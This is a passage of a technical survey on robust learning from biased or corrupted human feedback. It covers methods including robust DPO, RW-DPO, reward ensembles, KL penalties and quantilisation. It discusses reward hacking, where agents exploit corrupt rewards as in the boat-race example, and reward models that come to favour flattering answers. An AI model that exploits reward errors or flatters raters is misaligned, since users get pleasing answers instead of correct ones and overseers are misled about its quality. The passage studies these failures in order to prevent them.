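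These figures come from a user with an extreme bias, who at first notices fewer than three in 10,000 of the trusted option's failures. The test also worked when the user initially noticed about 8% of them. At about 11%, the forced version still worked, but the gentler one did not reach 95% accuracy within 600 rounds. A less biased user eventually loses confidence in the option if it keeps failing, and then behaves much like an unbiased user.

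The test can fail completely when the bias is static. Suppose a user overlooks a quarter of all successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, so $u=0.75$ and $v=0$. An option that works 80% of the time then appears to work 60% of the time. When the observer forces a failure, this user perceives a failure, and so does an unbiased user whose option really works 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two users' choices have the same distribution whatever schedule of forced failures the observer follows. If $v$ is above zero, the biased user sometimes mistakes a forced failure for a success, which the unbiased user never does, so the test can provide some information, but the paper doesn't establish how much.

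All the users were simulated. The researchers used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as the observer. Its confidence scores separated biased from unbiased users fairly well during forced failures, but its yes-or-no verdicts were right only 68% of the time with the longest records. When the same model played the user, it reported up to 35% of failures as successes when it had reason to be confident. This resembles the assumed bias but is only weak evidence about people.

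Testing real people would place a heavy burden on them. Biechy and colleagues expect that 16 failures in a row would frustrate users, destroy their trust or drive them away, and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. Most of that burden could fall on people with no bias. If one user in ten is biased and the test is wrong 5% of the time for both groups, about a third of the users it labels as biased are not, and even a correct label doesn't determine how the system should help.

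They recommend that real evaluations use consenting participants, low stakes and verifiable evidence. When raters compare answers, a developer could meet these conditions by planting comparisons among their usual work, such as one about a business plan in which the accountant has already found a mistake. If raters choose the flattering answer more often than careful experts do, this reveals their bias directly, whether or not it depends on their beliefs, and nobody has to deceive them about an outcome. However, planted comparisons measure only the biases the developer thought to test for, and raters who recognise them may judge them more carefully than their other work.

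## Learning when the bias is bounded but its form is unknown

Planted comparisons reveal only the biases a developer thought to test for. Some methods work without a list of biases by assuming a limit on how much of the feedback is wrong and looking for a reward or policy that does reasonably well for any errors within that limit. The strongest assumption of this kind is that every label has the same known chance of being wrong.

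### Labels that flip at a known rate

Suppose a faulty labelling tool reverses each comparison with probability $e$, whatever the answers say, and the learner knows that $e$ is, say, 0.2. Let $\ell_1$ be the Bradley–Terry loss on the label the rater intended and $\ell_0$ the loss on the opposite label. The learner sees only the label it was given, so we look for weights $a$ and $b$ on the given label and its opposite that produce the right loss on average:

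$$(1-e)(a\,\ell_1+b\,\ell_0)+e\,(a\,\ell_0+b\,\ell_1)=\ell_1.$$

This requires $(1-e)a+eb=1$ and $ea+(1-e)b=0$. Solving for $a$ and $b$ gives the corrected loss

$$\hat\ell=\frac{(1-e)\,\ell_{\text{given}}-e\,\ell_{\text{opposite}}}{1-2e}.$$

For example, if raters prefer answer A 70% of the time and $e=0.2$, A wins $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2=62\%$ of the recorded comparisons. In the average corrected loss, the weight on "A wins" is

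$$\frac{0.8\times0.62-0.2\times0.38}{0.6}=0.70,$$

so the learner recovers the original win rate and a reward gap of 0.85. The ordinary loss would give a gap of 0.49. The correction also works for the raters who pressed a random button one time in ten. Half of those presses are wrong by chance, so $e=0.05$, and the inferred gap between the good and poor answers returns from 2.8 to 5.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply this loss to direct preference optimisation and call the result robust DPO. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ features, and data that cover those features well, they prove that the loss in true reward shrinks with the number of comparisons $n$ like

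$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Robust DPO therefore needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as much data as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as much at $e=0.2$ and 25 times at $e=0.4$.

Label smoothing, a common alternative, uses a plus sign where the corrected loss has a minus and leaves out the division. In the example it moves the fitted win rate from 0.62 to 0.57, further from the true 0.70. Another alternative models the flips in the likelihood, so that the predicted recorded win rate is $(1-e)p+e(1-p)$. With unlimited data this recovers the true win rate, because the prediction matches 0.62 exactly when $p=0.70$. It does so even though, as Chowdhury and colleagues correctly object, the resulting loss is a biased estimate of the original loss.

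In the main experiment, GPT-2 Large learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and the researchers flipped 40% of the preference labels. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. With the flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and DPO with label smoothing scored 0.83. When the researchers used a separate reward model, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94, and label smoothing raised it to 0.87.

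In real datasets, $e$ is unknown. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values and kept 0.1, which gave robust DPO its best test accuracy. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO then improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for label smoothing. The labels alone don't determine $e$, since a win rate of 0.62 also fits $e=0$ and a smaller gap. But they can put an upper limit on it. If one answer wins 95% of many repeated comparisons, a uniform flip rate can't exceed 5%.

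The corrected loss also has no lower limit when each pair has only one label, as is usual in language-model datasets. If $d$ is the reward gap in favour of the labelled winner, the corrected loss on that label equals the ordinary loss minus $\tfrac{e}{1-2e}\,d$, so it keeps falling as $d$ grows. Like the loss corrected by expert labels, it therefore needs early stopping or some other limit on extreme scores.

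### Confusion matrices for rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* corrects scalar rewards in a similar way. The entry $c_{jk}$ of its confusion matrix $C$ is the probability that the agent observes reward $R_k$ when the true reward is $R_j$. If the vector $R$ lists the possible rewards, the agent replaces each observed reward with the matching entry of

$$\hat R=C^{-1}R.$$

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and the sensor reports 10% of the ones as zeros and 30% of the zeros as ones. To correct for these errors, the learner replaces each observed 1 with about 1.17 and each observed 0 with −0.5. The corrected reward then averages $0.9\times1.17-0.1\times0.5\approx1$ when the true reward is 1, and $0.3\times1.17-0.7\times0.5\approx0$ when it is 0.

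The paper proves that Q-learning with this correction needs at most on the order of $1/\det(C)^2$ times as many samples as it does with true rewards, or 2.8 times as many here. It also reports that the correction raised the PPO algorithm's average score on five Atari games by 84.6% at a 10% error rate and by 80.8% at a 30% error rate. In a continuing task with only two reward levels, the best policy is the same without the correction, because the average observed reward, $0.3+0.6r$, is the true reward $r$ rescaled and shifted. The correction can change the best policy only when there are more reward levels or the task can end.

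If $C$ is unknown, the method estimates it by treating the most common observation in each situation as the truth. This requires that the true reward in each situation never varies and that errors are usually in the minority. The shower robot's sensor shows 1 on every visit, so the method would treat the sensor as perfectly reliable. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the matrix to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals, and allows errors that change the best policy. The chance of an error still depends only on the size of the true reward.

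### When flips depend on content

Flattery breaks this assumption. In the business-plan example, unbiased raters would choose the flattering answer 27% of the time and the real raters choose it 73% of the time, which is what a tool that flipped every label would produce. Suppose such comparisons make up a tenth of the data and raters are unbiased on the rest, where the first answer really is better by 1. The average flip rate is then 0.1, and a learner that knows this gets:

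| | Flattering answer against blunt one | Other comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the data | 10% | 90% |
| True reward gap | −1 | 1 |
| Recorded win rate of the first answer | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Fitted gap, ordinary loss | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted gap, corrected with $e=0.1$ | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The correction makes both columns worse. For any $e$ below one half, it moves every win rate away from 0.5, so it cannot reverse a ranking that a majority of raters got wrong. Using a single confusion matrix for both flattering and blunt answers has the same limitation.

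Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, measured this in simulations where the reward is a weighted sum of features. They made the flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The robust DPO loss reduced the relative error in the weights from 0.67 to 0.56, but the angle between the estimated and true weights stayed at 0.59 radians. The angle matters more because rescaling the weights doesn't change any ranking.

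A developer could let the flip rate depend on features of the answers, and Luo and colleagues cite one method that does. That method gives the right result only if its model of the flips is correct, so the developer still has to model the bias.

### Finding the comparisons that are wrong

A weaker assumption is that most comparisons are sound and a small share may be wrong in any way at all. Bukharin and colleagues (2024), whose method Luo and colleagues describe, give each comparison its own adjustment $\delta_i$ and charge for using it. If $d_i$ is the reward gap in favour of the labelled winner, training minimises

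$$\sum_i\big[-\log\sigma(d_i+\delta_i)+\lambda\,|\delta_i|\big].$$

In ordinary training, a comparison influences the reward with a strength equal to the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. If this strength is below $\lambda$, the best adjustment is zero and the comparison keeps its full influence. Otherwise, the adjustment grows until the strength falls to exactly $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.6$, a label to which the model gives a 1% probability has strength 0.6 instead of 0.99, so if the label is wrong, some of the error remains.

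The guarantee requires the number of corrupted comparisons to grow more slowly than the dataset, for instance from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million. It doesn't cover the more realistic case where 1% of the labels are wrong no matter how large the dataset gets.

Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, does cover a fixed share. It gives each comparison a reliability weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and assumes that the recorded label has probability

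$$w_i\,p_i+(1-w_i)(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of that label under the model. At $w_i=1$ the method trusts the label, at ½ it ignores it, and at 0 it reverses it. Training starts from an ordinary DPO fit and alternates between two steps, updating the weights and then the policy. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label strongly enough.

Even a learner that knew the true reward couldn't identify every flipped label, because raters also make honest mistakes. If a label is equally likely to be flipped or not and the true rewards differ by $d$, the best possible test is wrong with probability $1/(1+\exp|d|)$. This error rate is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Luo and colleagues prove that finding every flip among $n$ comparisons requires reward gaps of about $\log n$, or roughly 10 for a dataset of 20,000.

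In their simulations where only clear-cut pairs had flipped labels, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. A penalised fit like that of Bukharin and colleagues flagged 99% of the flipped labels, but also 35% of the correct ones.

Luo and colleagues then trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on 19,852 comparisons after randomly flipping some of the labels. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a separate reward model preferred the resulting model's response to that of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. PLC-DPO is another 2026 method that mixes each label with its reversal.

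| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing, true rate known | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO, true rate known | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO perform no worse as the flip rate rises, but probably not because they find the wrong labels. RW-DPO detected only about 30% of the flips, and at least half of the labels it flagged were correct. PLC-DPO performed just as well, even though its corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than they would have by chance. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped. A more general effect, such as less overfitting, could explain much of the gain.

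The flips in this test were random, so it doesn't show how the methods would handle a shared bias, and they would probably handle one badly. RW-DPO's guarantee requires the first fit to point in roughly the right direction, and Luo and colleagues note that flips tied to a feature can prevent this. In the business-plan example, the first fit ranks the flattering answer higher, so an outlier detector would flag the labels from raters who noticed the mistake in the plan. In the simulations with feature-dependent flips, RW-DPO reduced the angle error only from 0.59 to 0.57, while a fit to the correct labels had an error of 0.15.

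### The error that more data cannot remove

If a fixed share of the labels can be wrong in any way, some error remains even with unlimited data. Suppose up to 10% of the labels on a pair are corrupt and A wins exactly half of the comparisons. The honest raters may prefer A 45% of the time, with corrupt labels that favour A 95% of the time, since $0.9\times0.45+0.1\times0.95=0.5$. Or they may prefer A 55% of the time, with corrupt labels that favour A 5% of the time. Both cases produce the same data. In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ may be corrupt and the recorded win rate is $s$, the honest win rate can lie anywhere between

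$$\frac{s-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{s}{1-\varepsilon},$$

within the limits of 0 and 1. Here that is 44% to 56%, or a reward gap between −0.22 and 0.22.

The uncertainty of 0.22 assumes that the corruption is spread evenly. Suppose comparisons between a flattering answer and a blunt one make up 5% of the dataset. Raising the flattering answer's win rate from 27% to 73% takes corrupt labels on 63% of those comparisons, or about 3% of the whole dataset. Corrupting that 3% can therefore make the learned reward rank the flattering answer first every time. If the same prompts make up 5% of use, the average regret is about 0.05, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it. The bound of Shi, Liang and colleagues for several imperfect sources also contains a term that more such data does not reduce.

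Mandal and colleagues (2024) study offline learning, where the learner has a fixed dataset and can't collect more. An $\varepsilon$-fraction of the comparisons is corrupt, and the guarantees for the resulting policy depend on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the behaviour the learner is considering. Coverage matters because, as in the flattery example, if a kind of answer appears in less than an $\varepsilon$-fraction of the comparisons, every label about it could be false.

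### Training for the worst mixture of data

Distributionally robust training prepares for a mismatch between the training data and the cases that matter. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the worst average over all reweightings $Q$ of the data $P$, with a charge for moving far from $P$:

$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\eta\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[\exp(\ell/\eta)\big].$$

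The worst-case reweighting gives each comparison a weight proportional to $\exp(\ell/\eta)$. At $\eta=1$, a label the model assigns 5% probability counts 18 times as much as one it assigns 90%.

Giving more weight to the comparisons that the model fits badly is useful if they come from rare prompts that will matter more after deployment. Mandal and colleagues (2025) developed versions of RLHF and DPO for such shifts in prompts. But wrong labels also have a high loss, so the method gives the most weight to the least reliable data when labels are wrong. Methods for corrupt labels have to give these comparisons less weight instead. A developer can't distinguish a rare prompt from a wrong label by the loss alone, and so has to decide which problem is more likely.

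Other researchers apply distributional robustness to the noise itself. Dr. DPO, one such method cited by Luo and colleagues, had a lower average win rate than PLC-DPO when PLC-DPO's developers compared them. Neither kind of robustness corrects a bias that all raters share, because a reward that predicts their choices well has a low loss even if those choices are wrong.

### Pessimism and reward-model ensembles

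Instead of repairing the reward, a learner can accept that it is uncertain and choose a policy that is safe under every plausible one. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of plausible rewards, the pessimistic policy solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\Big).$$

Keeping the reference policy guarantees a value of 0, so if the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}$, the solution is never worse than the reference policy.

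In the business-plan example, if we know only that the flattery bonus is between 0 and 3, either answer could be the better one. Moving towards either answer could therefore lower the true reward, so the pessimistic policy keeps the reference policy's even split.

Developers usually approximate $\mathcal{R}$ with an ensemble, which is a group of reward models trained with different random starting points or on different parts of the data. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that covers the usual ways of combining their scores. An imagined adversary may replace the ensemble's distribution of scores $p$ with a worse one, $Q$, but pays for the difference. The answer's effective reward is

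$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}=-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[\exp(-r/\tau)\big].$$

When $\tau$ is very large, this is the ensemble's mean, and when $\tau$ is close to zero, it is the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\tau)$, which is the common rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\tau$ as in the policy's KL penalty, but say the two can differ.

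Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4.

| $\tau$ | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.60 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives a value far below the lowest score, which Hahami and colleagues criticise as more pessimistic than the ensemble justifies. They still recommend the variance rule as the default because the exact formula is sensitive to single low scores in a small ensemble. However, the variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

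Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. It cites Coste and colleagues (2024), who found that pessimistic ensembles reduce exploitation of reward-model errors. It also cites Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who found the same but noted that ensemble members can share errors.

Shared errors are the central problem for human bias. If every member of an ensemble learns from the same raters, they all overrate flattery by 2. With 10,000 labels on the business-plan pair, the variance of the fitted gap is about 0.0005, so at $\tau=1$ the variance rule would subtract about 0.00025, far too little to correct the error. Disagreement within an ensemble shows where the data don't determine the reward, such as on answers unlike any that raters saw. A consistent bias makes the members agree, so the ensemble's estimated uncertainty is low even though the reward is wrong.

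### What the KL penalty assumes

Liu and colleagues recommend the KL penalty partly because the reward model may be misspecified. We can work out how much misspecification it tolerates. Let $\Delta(y)=r(y)-R^*(y)$ be the amount by which the learned reward overrates answer $y$. A standard inequality about KL divergence gives, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R^*]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(\Delta/\tau)\big].$$

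The first two terms on the right are the ordinary RLHF objective, and the last doesn't depend on $\pi$, so RLHF with a KL penalty maximises a lower bound on the true reward. The last term accounts for errors in the learned reward. The table compares its value for an error that is rare in the reference policy and one that is common.

| $\tau$ | 1 answer in 10,000 overrated by 10 | 1 answer in 10 overrated by 2 |
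| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 0.93 |

A strong penalty almost eliminates the danger from the rare error. For the common error in the flattery example, the allowance can't fall below the average overrating of 0.2, no matter how strong the penalty is.

### Quantilisation

A quantiliser samples from the best-scoring fraction of a reference distribution instead of looking for the single best option. For a language model, it could draw many answers from the reference policy, keep the 10% with the highest learned reward and return one at random. If it keeps a fraction $f$, no answer becomes more than $1/f$ times as likely as under the reference policy. At $f=0.1$, an answer that appears once in 10,000 draws from the reference policy is returned at most once in 1,000, even if the reward model gives it a score that is far too high. The KL-penalised policy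 at $\tau=1$ chose such an answer 45% of the time in the earlier example.

This protection also depends on errors being rare. If 10% of the reference policy's answers are flattering and the reward model scores those answers highest, the top 10% of answers are all flattering. In the top half ($f=0.5$), a fifth of the answers are flattering.

Everitt and colleagues use a version for environments where the agent can stay in any state. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. Suppose at most $q$ of the $n$ states are corrupt. If $m$ states pass the threshold, the agent picks a sound one with probability at least $1-q/m$ and then gets at least $\delta$ a step, so its average regret is at most

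$$1-\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{m}\right).$$

Under their assumption that good states are plentiful, $m$ is at least $(1-\delta)n$. The best threshold is then $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/n}$, which limits the average regret to

$$1-\Big(1-\sqrt{q/n}\Big)^2.$$

If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the limit is 0.06. Choosing at random avoids the near-total failure of the reward-maximising and Bayesian agents, which always choose the option they rank highest.

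Other kinds of randomness don't necessarily help. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt one. An agent that occasionally picks a random action will usually land in the corrupt state, because more actions lead there. The quantiliser picks at random among states, so it chooses the good one half the time.

On the 25-tile grid with one corrupt tile, where good tiles are worth 0.9, the average true rewards over 100 runs were:

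| Good tiles | Q-learning | Quantiliser, $\delta=0.2$ | $\delta=0.5$ | $\delta=0.8$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The results varied widely between runs because each agent settles on one tile and may pick the wrong one. The result in the first row is also worse than the method should produce. Only the good tile and the corrupt one pass any of these thresholds, so choosing between them at random would average 0.45. Something other than chance must have favoured the corrupt tile. The regret bound doesn't apply to this grid, where most tiles are poor.

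In most real tasks, an agent can't collect a high reward by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues define a general quantiliser that samples from policies that collect reward from different states, but it has to evaluate every possible policy, and they call it unsuitable for practical use. They are more hopeful about the boat race, where going in circles scored only about 20% more than winning. A quantiliser could accept the lower score and choose from many policies that finish the race.

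### What caution costs when the feedback was right

In the earlier example with ten rooms, the recommended threshold is 0.55, so a quantiliser picks one of rooms 6 to 10. If rooms 1 and 10 are corrupt, it loses 0.38 a step on average, while an agent that trusts the rewards loses 0.9. If no room is corrupt, the trusting agent loses nothing and the quantiliser loses 0.2.

Corrected losses can also increase error when no labels are flipped. In Luo and colleagues' simulations without flips, ordinary DPO had a relative error of 0.16 and RW-DPO 0.18. The robust DPO loss, which still assumed that some labels were flipped, had an error of 0.45.

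The regret from pessimism depends on how wide a range of biases the developer allows for. The last table shows the regret in the business-plan example, starting from an even split between the two answers. In both columns raters choose the flattering answer 73% of the time, but in the second column they are right.

| Policy | Blunt answer better by 1 | Flattering answer better by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
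| Trusts the learned reward, $\tau=1$ | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Trusts the learned reward, $\tau=0.1$ | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pessimistic, bonus between 0 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pessimistic, bonus between 0 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With the wide range, the pessimistic policy learns nothing from the feedback, so it loses 0.5 either way. With the narrow range, the flattering answer scores higher under every plausible reward, so the pessimistic policy always chooses it. If the real bonus is 2, that policy does as badly as one with no precautions against bias.
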